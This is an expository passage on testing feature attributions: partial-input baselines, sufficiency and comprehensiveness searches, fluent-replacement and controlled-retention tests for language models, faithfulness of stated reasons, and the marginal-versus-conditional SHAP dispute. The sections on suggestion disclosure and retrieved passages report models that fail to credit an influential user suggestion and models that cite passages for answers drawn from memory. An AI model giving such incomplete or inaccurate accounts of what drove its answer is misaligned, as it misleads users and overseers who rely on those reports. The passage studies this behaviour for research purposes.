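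Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models given both sentences also rely heavily on these clues. Their best model was right on 93.4% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but on 72.7% of those that the classifier got wrong. This is indirect evidence, since the second group may simply be harder. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the claim directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a model could solve without the full premise or with simple word patterns, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. They changed the premise so that she was in the Sahara instead of a green field.

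A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer and been wrong every time. Their model was right in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% when the label changed from "neither" to "implied". So the model usually used the premise, even though the hypothesis alone would often have been enough.

Other models do ignore part of their input. *NepOOC-M* (2026) describes classifiers that judge whether a caption misrepresents a news image. Swapping the images between examples, or making them black, changed at most 1 of 228 predictions. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests language models that locate errors in an AI agent's work. It moves a superficial cue, which should not affect the answer, and leaves the error in place, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

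A good score from part of the input doesn't always mean the dataset is bad. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options without the question. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on grade-school science. In their written reasoning, the models often guessed at the missing question. These guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. This suggests that some of the success came from skill and knowledge, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

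Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of patterns in the benchmark. They train a language model on the text of four-fifths of a benchmark's questions, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been the test set. On VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, this training raised the score without video from 24.7 to 42.7. The answer to more than half of the benchmark's counting questions is "2". On the exam questions of MMMU, the score barely changed, from 34.2 to 33.6, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of them without the image. This suggests that GPT-4o's success came from prior knowledge rather than from patterns in the questions.

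### When a partial-input baseline fails

A low score from a partial-input baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding a code word to each sentence of an SNLI pair:

| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Implied | Neither | Contradicted |
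| C | Contradicted | Implied | Neither |
| E | Neither | Contradicted | Implied |

As in the XOR model, neither code reveals the label by itself, because every code word appears with all three labels. A model given both sentences can look up the label from the pair of codes without using the meaning of either sentence.

They found a milder version in the real data. A hypothesis-only model got 70.1% right, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the examples it had got wrong. For instance, given the noun "camera", the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction; in the training data, people near cameras tend to be smiling.

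Chance can also make a baseline look better than it is. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times each without the images. It passed 67 at least once but only 4 every time, which suggests that most of the passes were lucky guesses.

### Why the top k may not be the best k

Taking the top few features from a ranking can fail to give a small sufficient set, even when the ranking is accurate. In the review "great aroma not bad", deleting "not" lowers the score by 0.50, "great" by 0.40, "bad" by 0.25 and "aroma" by 0. The top two words, "not" and "great", score 0.70 together, while "great" and "aroma" score 0.90. "Not" matters in the full review only because it reverses "bad", and when "bad" is absent it lowers the score.

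Sometimes no single ranking has the best k features at the top for every k. Suppose a model outputs 0.6 when given feature a, 0.9 when given both b and c, and the larger value when given all three. Neither b nor c has any effect alone. The best single feature is a, but the best pair is b and c, so a ranking that starts with a cannot have the best pair as its top two.

The same problem appears in real models. In a test on beer reviews with a threshold of 0.85, Carter and colleagues took as many top features from LIME and integrated gradients as their own subsets contained. These sets often fell far short of the threshold.

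Checking every set is rarely possible. A text of 24 words has 42,504 sets of five, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* notes that finding the best small set is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Hase and colleagues therefore used Parallel Local Search, which starts from ten random sets of the required size. In each set, it tries swapping one kept word for one hidden word and accepts the swap only if the score improves.

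They allowed 1,000 passes through the model for each set. The table shows results, in percentage points, for models trained with random removals. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, Evidence Inference covers clinical trials, and MultiRC tests reading comprehension.

| Dataset | Score | LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Sufficiency score | −1.56 | −2.51 | −3.52 |
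| BoolQ | Comprehensiveness | 36.25 | 31.62 | 47.80 |
| Evidence Inference | Sufficiency score | −14.92 | −12.69 | −20.33 |
| Evidence Inference | Comprehensiveness | 33.97 | 26.48 | 38.71 |
| MultiRC | Sufficiency score | −5.90 | −5.97 | −9.77 |
| MultiRC | Comprehensiveness | 28.57 | 22.19 | 26.96 |

Across five datasets and two kinds of training, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, while LIME did better on comprehensiveness in seven of ten. Parallel Local Search had the best sufficiency score every time and the best comprehensiveness in nine of ten. On texts from a sixth dataset that were short enough to check every possible set of features, Parallel Local Search came within 0.01 points of the best possible scores, and LIME was about 3 to 4 points behind.

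LIME has one practical advantage, since a single ranking provides sets of every size, while a search has to start again for each size. When Hase and colleagues split the 1,000 passes among four sizes, the search methods still did better in 15 of 24 comparisons, and LIME did better in 8.

The negative sufficiency scores mean that the models were more confident with most of the document removed than with all of it. On Evidence Inference, the best sets raised confidence by about 20 points even though these models were trained on shortened texts, so unfamiliarity with missing words is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A search for the highest confidence also tends to drop words that count against the prediction, which can make the model more confident than it is on the full document.

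## Applying the test to language models

Most of the tests so far involved models that return a label or a number. A tester can also remove or isolate features when a model writes text, but has more to decide. A feature may be a word, a fact in the prompt, a retrieved passage (text that a search system adds to the prompt) or a step in the model's written reasoning. The output is a sequence of words, and it may vary between runs of the same prompt. Gaps in the text also cause more trouble for most current language models than for BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words. These models were trained to predict the next word of intact text, so text with gaps differs from their training data.

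### Defining the output

| Task | Output to watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a label | Probability of the label word, or its lead over the next likeliest label | Ignores anything else the model would write |
| Give a long answer | Log-probability of the original answer, with its wording fixed | Mixes important words with unimportant ones |
| Continue a text | Distance between the next-word probabilities before and after the change | Doesn't show whether the meaning changed |
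| Answer a question or make a decision | A newly generated answer, compared with the old one | Needs repeated runs and a rule for matching answers |

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual formula for a fixed answer. If Y is the original answer, X the question and C the set of passages, the score of passage cᵢ is

sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

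The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score can reflect changes in wording as well as in content. Suppose the answer is "According to the records, the bridge opened in 1932", and removing a passage lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.8 to 0.2. This adds 1.39 to the score, using natural logarithms. If the probability of the opening phrase also falls, from 0.5 to 0.1, that adds 1.61, more than the date does. A tester who cares about the date should calculate the score from the token for "1932" alone.

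Generating a new answer after a removal shows what a user would see, but the tester also needs to rerun the unaltered prompt because answers can vary between runs. If a model recommends the same adviser in 70% of runs both before and after a removal, the removal had no visible effect, even though 30% of the altered runs differ from the original answer.

### Replacing words with fluent alternatives

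Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoided gaps by having a second language model rewrite the important words. One model, the predictor, classifies a text. An attribution method then ranks the tokens by how much they favour the predicted label over the next likeliest one. The second model, the editor, has learned to fill gaps so that a text fits a given label. The test has four steps:

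1. Mask the top 10% of the tokens.
2. Give the editor the masked text and the predictor's second-choice label.
3. Run the predictor on the editor's version.
4. If the label hasn't changed, mask another 10% and repeat, stopping at 50%.

A ranking does well if the label changes after the editor has rewritten only a small share of the text.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used the predictor's own probabilities to check how familiar the altered texts were. A text counted as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of a sample of 200 originals. The predictor was Gemma-2b, either fine-tuned for each task or in a general version trained to follow instructions. For the general version, with film-review sentences and a gradient-based ranking, replacing words with mask tokens put 94.8% of the altered texts off-distribution, compared with 19.9% for deleting the words and 1.4% to 8.3% for the three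 editors. For the fine-tuned version, the rates were close to zero for every method of altering the text. They interpret this as resilience, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to odd text, so the check may not have worked for that version.

The editors also gave more consistent results. For the general version, the ranking of the attribution methods was similar with all three editors but varied widely between the other replacement rules.

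The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked with one of the editors, using 200 texts from each dataset. Lower percentages are better. Erasure means setting one token at a time to zero. The news task has four topics.

| Method | Film reviews, fine-tuned | News, fine-tuned | Film reviews, general | News, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
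| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

Simple methods clearly beat random order on film reviews with the fine-tuned model, but no method consistently beat it on news with the general model. The 50% limit reduces the differences between methods, because a text whose label never changes counts as 50%. Integrated gradients may also have done poorly because it was calculated roughly, using only five points between the baseline and the input.

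A changed label doesn't prove that the original words were necessary, because the editor's words can add evidence, as the generated replacements described earlier can. In "The film is really good", the editor could turn the review negative by replacing "really" with "not", while deleting "really" would leave it positive. A ranking can therefore score well on this test by finding good places to insert contrary evidence, even if the words in those places didn't support the original label.

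### Controlling how much text remains

Some tests remove words at random, with probabilities based on the attribution scores. In the version that *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* examines, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding and a 20% chance of having it set to zero. The test then measures H, the Hellinger distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the change. This is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If H₀ is the distance after setting every token to zero, the scores are

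- Soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H after keeping tokens according to their scores) / H₀
- Soft comprehensiveness = H after removing tokens according to their scores / H₀

Higher is better for both, unlike the ERASER sufficiency score.

A method can improve its soft sufficiency just by giving every word a higher attribution score, because the expected number of words kept equals the sum of the scores. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores had the best soft sufficiency, at 0.132, compared with 0.032 to 0.089 for the six methods.

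The 2026 protocol corrects this by raising each score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. Suppose one method scores four words 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first method keeps 2 words on average and the second keeps 1.2. With a target of 0.3, α is 2 for the first method and 1 for the second, which makes their scores identical.

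The researchers repeated the test at 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compared the areas under the curves. Averaged over five datasets, random scores now had the lowest sufficiency on both language models. But they still beat three of the eight attribution methods on comprehensiveness with one model and two with the other. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest comprehensiveness on both models, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

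Keeping the same amount of text for each method doesn't make the altered inputs resemble the text the model was trained on. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one model's average comprehensiveness ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, depending on the method. A value above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them. The loss of evidence alone probably doesn't explain these values, although a few questions with a very small H₀ could inflate the average.

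### Testing the reasons a model states

A language model can also rank its own reasons, and a tester can check that ranking like any other. In September 2026, Pawar and colleagues tested such rankings from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. They count each GPT-5.4 setting as a separate model, for a total of eight models.

The task of matching clients with financial advisers, described earlier, used 13 advisers and 100 invented clients with 18 details each. The risk-rating task used 100 invented prompts and a scale from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky segments from eight categories, such as personal information, illegal advice and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). The model chose its three reasons from a fixed list. When the researchers repeated the query, the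 wording of about a quarter of the reasons changed with the list, compared with about nine in ten without it.

They altered each input as follows:

| Test | Client details | Risks in a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Change one detail to the most different valid value | Delete one risky segment |
| Sufficiency | Keep one detail and mark the other 17 as unknown | Keep the ordinary request and one risky segment |

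They ran each altered input three times at temperature 0, a setting that minimises random variation. The necessity score is the share of valid runs in which the decision changed, and the sufficiency score is the share in which it stayed the same. They scored uncited features the same way. The results below are averages over the eight models.

| Result | Clients, necessity | Clients, sufficiency | Prompts, necessity | Prompts, sufficiency |
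|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the stated order and the scores | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |
| Cases where an uncited feature beat the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |
| Average score of the best uncited feature | 0.698 | 0.492 | 0.365 | 0.112 |

The stated reasons were far from perfect, but they were informative. Three client details picked at random would be the top three only once in 816 tries, so, ties aside, an uncited detail would almost always score higher than at least one of them. The 57.6% figure probably also overstates the omissions, because the highest-scoring of the 15 uncited details owes part of its rank to luck in its three runs. New runs of that detail would remove this advantage. Even with it, the three highest-scoring uncited details had an average necessity of 0.561, slightly below the 0.584 for the three cited ones.

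The instructions told models to consider both whether changing a feature would change the outcome and whether the feature alone would determine it. Because the two measures often order the reasons differently, no single ranking could match both closely.

More reasoning effort helped GPT-5.4 choose features but not order them. An uncited client detail scored higher on sufficiency than the weakest cited one in 76% of responses with no reasoning and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting. For prompts, the rate fell from 25% to 3%. The correlations with the stated order didn't improve steadily. On prompts, the models as a group cited jailbreaks most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on both measures.

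A further check suggests that some of the measured necessity came from wording. For two of the Claude models, the researchers replaced a risky segment with a different example of the same risk. The rating still changed in about 31% of runs for the top-ranked reason, 33% for the second and 31% for the third. These percentages include one-point changes and aren't adjusted for how often the rating would change on an unaltered prompt.

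The study measures how well the stated reasons predict the effects of changing the input. It can't show that a model used those reasons or had any access to its own processing, because the model could produce a similar list from general knowledge of how people choose advisers.

### Disclosing the influence of a suggestion

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) tests whether models disclose when a user's suggestion changed their answer. Each model answered a question that came with a suggested answer, then stated what its answer had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and sampled four new answers. If the model had adopted the suggestion, they classed it as influential when at most one new answer matched the original and as non-influential when at least three did. They excluded cases with exactly two matches. They also classed a suggestion as non-influential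 if the model had not adopted it.

Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance but don't remove it. Suppose a model adopts a suggestion that it would have matched half the time anyway. The test then has a 31% chance of classifying the suggestion as influential, a 31% chance of classifying it as non-influential, and a 38% chance of leaving the case out.

They scored the statements by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model credited influential suggestions and how often it left non-influential ones uncredited. Guessing gives 0.50. On 1,708 questions, eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of non-influential ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

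Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, but this didn't carry over to its final answer. Its acknowledgments had a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in the answer. Training the final statement directly on the results of the removal test raised its balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86.

Part of that gain is easy to obtain. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. In the harder cases, where the answer and the suggestion match, the rule does no better than chance, while the trained model scored 0.77.

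The test measures whether the suggestion changed the answer, so a suggestion that only made the model more confident counts as non-influential. A suggestion that pushed the model towards a third answer also counts as non-influential.

### Retrieved passages

Systems that answer questions from retrieved passages often cite those passages, but the answer may not have come from them. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that a model can write an answer entirely from memory that agrees with the passage, and the output looks the same as if the model had used the passage.

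Deleting a passage may not reveal whether the model used it. Suppose two passages say that a bridge opened in 1932. If the tester deletes one, the other still provides the date, and if the tester deletes both, the model may recall it from training. One rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* attributes an answer entirely to memory when no single deletion lowers the answer's probability. The rule could therefore attribute the date to memory even if the model took it from the passages.

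Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, change the fact instead of deleting it. They replace the date throughout the passages, for example changing 1932 to 1961, and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it answers 1961 and its memory if it answers 1932. They discard answers that give neither date. In the main test, they gave six open models the same 800 questions, with five passages per question.

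Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory, depending on the model. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the rate rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

How often a model gives the true date instead of the false one in the passage depends on how far the tester moves the date. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model may therefore follow a passage when its date is plausible but not when it is absurd. An early version of the test left the original dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates because models could take the answer from there.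 In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer gave the false date but also included the true one and an objection to the source. The test counts these answers as coming from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues also show that an answer that survives deletion does not necessarily come from memory. With no passages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value for 220 of 425 claims. But when the passages contained a false value, it gave that value in 191 of those 220 cases. Measures based on deleting one passage ranked an answer from memory above one from the passages 54% to 67% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Comparing the model's probabilities at the token that carried the disputed value, with and without all the passages, raised the average to 79%.

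Changing a value in the passages makes them conflict with the model's memory, which rarely happens in ordinary retrieval. The test shows which source the model follows when the two disagree. When they agree, either source may be enough for the answer, as in the OR model, and the test can't show which one the model used. It also covers only answers with a number that appears in the passages.

### Steps in written reasoning

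When the features are reasoning steps, the tester can also either delete or change them. Suppose a model writes that 12 apples minus 5 leaves 7, and that 7 apples at $2 each cost $14. If the tester deletes the 7, the model can recalculate it and still answer $14. Changing the 7 to an 8 is more informative. If the answer becomes $16, the model used the written number. If it stays at $14, the model may have ignored the step or corrected it.

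Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, list several existing tests of this kind, which include corrupting the reasoning, generating it again from a chosen step, and making a model forget the knowledge that a step uses. Their own test intervenes inside the model. They ran each question twice, once with a direct answer and once with written reasoning before the answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, as in the Geneformer study, to find the internal features active in both runs at the point of answering. They then subtracted the shared features from the direct run and measured the fall in the probability of the answer:

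Δp = P(answer | original activity) − P(answer | activity without the shared features)

They tested five open models on four sets of science, logic and mathematics questions. Average falls ranged from 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B on easy science questions. A fall can't exceed the answer's original probability, so differences between datasets partly reflect how confident the models were. Four controls tested whether the shared features were special:

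| Features removed | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random features active in only one run | Check whether any active features would do | Almost no fall |
| Random features active only in the direct run | Check whether being shared matters | Almost no fall |
| Features active only in the direct run, matched for the size of the change | Check whether the size of the change explains the fall | Almost no fall |
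| Shared features plus random ones from the direct run | Check whether the shared set missed anything important | Almost the same fall as for the shared features alone |

Removing the most strongly active features lowered the probability slightly more than removing the same number of shared features. The shared features may therefore matter largely because they are strongly active.

Other checks tested for trivial explanations. Leaving out features that represent the answer letters A to D preserved 99.7% of the effect on average. Leaving out features shared in more than 90% of questions preserved 87% on average, but only 30% for Llama-3.1-8B on the logic questions. Much of the effect in that case may have come from general features of multiple-choice questions. In an isolation test, the shared features alone restored the answer's full probability on average, while random sets of the same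 size restored 45% of it.

These results are good evidence that the direct answer depends on internal features that are also active after reasoning, but they don't show that the written steps produced the answer. Both runs end in the same answer, so the shared features may represent a choice the model has already made. The check on answer letters would miss such a feature if it represented the content of the chosen option instead of its letter. Wang and colleagues found similar effects when they removed the shared features from the run with reasoning, but they again intervened at the point of answering and left every written step intact. They also excluded every question on which reasoning changed the model's answer.

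## What the results show about causes in the model and in the world

A removal test can show that a feature affects a model's output, but this does not establish that the feature affects the outcome in the world. A small example with two identical features shows how much the two effects can differ.

### Two barometers

Suppose a weather station has two barometers side by side. The feature x₁ is 1 when the first barometer reads low and 0 otherwise, and x₂ records the second barometer in the same way. Both instruments work perfectly, so x₁ and x₂ are equal on every day in the records. In this simplified world, a storm follows low air pressure and never occurs without it. Three models predict every recorded storm correctly:

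| Input (x₁, x₂) | Occurs in the records? | f = x₁ | g = x₂ | h = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Never | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | Never | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Even a century of readings from the station might not show which of these models it has, but a single run on the impossible input (1, 0) would. That run wouldn't rule out every other model, since g and the AND model both output 0 there. Running (0, 1) as well separates g from AND and completes the table, so the tester then knows the model's output for every input. With 20 binary features, the complete table would have more than a million rows.

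Even the complete table doesn't show what causes storms. If the station uses f, moving the first barometer's needle changes the forecast but not the weather. Air pressure is a common cause of both readings and the storm, and it is hidden because the table has no column for it. The same records could also have come from a world in which one of the features causes the outcome. In the table below, an arrow points from a cause to its effect, y is the outcome and Z is a hidden variable.

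| What produces the data | Does setting x₁ change y? | Does setting x₂ change y? |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ← x₁ → y | Yes | No |
| x₁ ← x₂ → y | No | Yes |
| Z → x₁, Z → x₂ and Z → y | No | No |

Any of the three models could have come from any of these three worlds, so using the impossible inputs to identify the model doesn't rule out any of the worlds.

### Equally accurate models in practice

Exact duplicate features are rare in real data, but near duplicates are common. D'Amour and colleagues studied models that predict the pressure inside a person's eyes from genetic variants. Many of these variants are so strongly correlated that it is hard to separate their effects using the data. They built 1,000 linear models, each using a different representative from every cluster of correlated variants. The models did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied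 much more on participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

Changing the random seed can have a similar effect. In the same study, 50 copies of the ResNet-50 image network trained with different seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The greater spread shows that the networks' responses to pixelation depended partly on chance, not only on the training data.

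Realistic inputs can also reveal differences between models when the training data don't determine the right response. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on ordinary text. The researchers then changed the gender of pronouns in sentences that mentioned a profession, and measured how much this changed the probability that the pronoun referred to the person in that profession. The correlation between this change and the share of women in the profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, so models with nearly the same accuracy relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees.

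*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) builds this ambiguity into its training data. Networks learn to classify strings of brackets from a million examples. Every positive example has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nests them properly, while every negative example fails both conditions. A network can therefore classify all the examples by either counting the brackets or checking their nesting. Strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, reveal which rule a network learned.

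In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several networks together and penalized similar gradients to make the networks differ. This produced three models that gave the same answers to most questions about photographs while relying on different visual clues.

Teney and colleagues point out that different gradients alone aren't enough, because two models can respond to different features and still agree on every natural input. The barometer models f and g have perpendicular gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but respond identically whenever the two readings move together. They therefore also penalized gradients that pointed away from realistic changes. The difference between f and g doesn't affect the station's forecasts until a barometer breaks, when the input (1, 0) may actually occur.

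Differences between models also limit what we can learn about the data from a feature's importance in one model. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) measures importance by shuffling a feature's values across cases and recording how much worse the model does. For some features, importance ranged from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest possible values, across decision trees with close to the best accuracy. Analysts can report that range instead of a single number, as *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* recounts. For each barometer, the range would run from no importance to full importance, which would correctly show that the station could do without either one, but not whether a barometer causes storms.

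### Changing the input and changing the world

A tester can find out what drives the station's forecast without a theory of the weather. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers someone enters into the program. The true features may influence one another in unknown ways, but the program computes its output from the entered numbers, so those numbers cause the output. Setting some of them and running the program is therefore an experiment on the model.

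Changing a feature in the world may change others too, and the model will respond to all of them. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) gives the example of a lender that must stop using applicants' precise locations to predict default. After the lender updates the model, changing the location column has no effect on the prediction. But when an applicant moves house, the distance to work changes, and the model still uses that distance. Suppose the estimated probability of default is 0.10 plus 0.002 for each mile of the commute. A move that lengthens the commute from 10 to 40 miles raises the estimate from 0.12 to 0.18, although changing the location column alone would leave it at 0.12.

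| Change | What else changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the location column | Nothing | Whether the model uses the column |
| Someone edits the location and recalculates the commute | The commute column | Whether moving would change the prediction |
| The applicant moves | The real commute and anything else that follows | Whether moving changes the chance of default |

Their method, CAFÉ, automates the second test. It takes a causal graph that shows which features depend on the target, fits an equation for each of those features, and recalculates them after changing the target. The applicant's income stays the same because it is associated with location only through a shared cause. If M is the model and the target changes from θ₀ to θ₁, the total influence for one applicant is

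τ_total = M(input recalculated for θ₁) − M(input recalculated for θ₀)

The direct influence uses the same formula with every other feature held fixed.

On two benchmark networks with known causal graphs, CAFÉ correctly identified which of two models had more remaining influence 92% to 93% of the time, while existing checks were correct at most 71% of the time. Checks that change one input at a time passed every model in which the influence came only through other features, because they don't measure that kind of influence. CAFÉ can measure it, but only if someone supplies the causal graph. Even then, the result describes the model's prediction and doesn't show whether moving house makes anyone more likely to default.

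### The dispute over replacement values

The difference between a model and its data also matters in a dispute about how to replace removed features. Marginal replacement chooses new values without regard to the remaining features, while conditional replacement chooses values consistent with them. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement but approximated it with marginal replacement, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal replacement.

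Their example is f = x₁ with two features that are always equal. Suppose both barometers read low, as they do on half of all days. The Shapley calculation needs the average output for each set of features the tester might keep:

| Features kept | Average of f, marginal replacement | Average of f, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

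Under marginal replacement, adding x₂ never changes the average, so its Shapley value is 0. Under conditional replacement, keeping x₂ = 1 forces the redrawn x₁ to be 1 too. Adding x₂ first therefore raises the average by 1/2, and adding x₂ after x₁ raises the average by 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4, although f does not depend on x₂.

Repeating the calculation for the other two models shows what each choice can detect:

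| Model | Marginal values for x₁ and x₂ | Conditional values for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| g = x₂ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| h = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Marginal replacement distinguishes the three models because it runs them on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Conditional replacement never runs them on those inputs, so it gives all three the same explanation. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is an advantage, because models that behave identically on all real data should get the same explanation, and a model's response to an impossible input may be meaningless when training never constrained it.

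They also show how marginal replacement can hide discrimination. If the other features determine an applicant's sex, a developer can replace the sex column in the model's formula with a calculation from those features. The new model makes the same predictions for every real applicant, but its marginal Shapley value for sex is zero.

Frye and colleagues showed this with census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The two models gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional explanations of the two models stayed similar.

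Both explanations are accurate if the reader knows what each one measures. The marginal value correctly indicates that entering a different sex has little or no effect on the second model's predictions. But those predictions must still differ between men and women much as before, since so few of them changed. An auditor who takes a marginal value of zero as proof of equal treatment will be wrong. The conditional value reveals the difference between men and women but doesn't identify which columns the model uses to reproduce it.

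Frye and colleagues also ran an experiment on artificial data with 20 features. In ordinary cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified every outlier, and the researchers counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the highest scores. With marginal replacement, a quarter of explanations were wrong when there was little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement had a much lower error rate. Marginal replacement had mixed values from different cases, which created new outliers and distorted the scores. However, the researchers judged explanations by how they had generated the data, so an explanation they counted as wrong could still describe how the detector responds to mixed inputs.

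Much of the dispute arises when testers combine many replacements into a Shapley value. When a tester replaces only one feature, neither rule can credit a feature that the model ignores, as König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) show in *Relative Feature Importance*. But conditional replacement can restore the removed value, as it did with the missed payments, so the barometer gets a score of zero even though f uses it.

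König and colleagues propose an intermediate rule under which the new value has to fit only a chosen set of features. For example, a bank could redraw an applicant's missed payments to fit their income without making them fit the collections flag. The researchers accept that fitting fewer features produces stranger inputs, but argue that these inputs reveal more about how the model works, which is valuable when safety is the concern.

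### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Their LendingClub experiment, described in the first section, is an example of the first case. A refused applicant wants to know what drove this model's estimate, so crediting a feature that the model ignores does not help. Ranking features by marginal values worked better in that experiment. This was expected because the model is linear, and in a linear model a marginal value equals the change from resetting the feature.

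Conditional values spread credit among correlated features. In one of the paper's simulations, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8 and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

Applicants can also draw only limited conclusions from the loan experiment. It edited one column at a time, whereas repaying a debt may change several. It measured only the model's estimate, which can fall without the applicant becoming more likely to repay.

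The leukaemia experiment is an example of the second case, because the researchers wanted to find genes worth testing in a laboratory and had no interest in the particular model. Conditional values did better there. Chen and colleagues also got a similar benefit by training an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features, and then using marginal values. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

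| Question | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| Which columns does this model use? | Marginal replacement |
| Does the prediction carry information about a feature that the developer excluded? | Conditional replacement |
| Which correlated features should researchers test as possible causes? | Conditional replacement, or marginal replacement with a model that spreads its weights |
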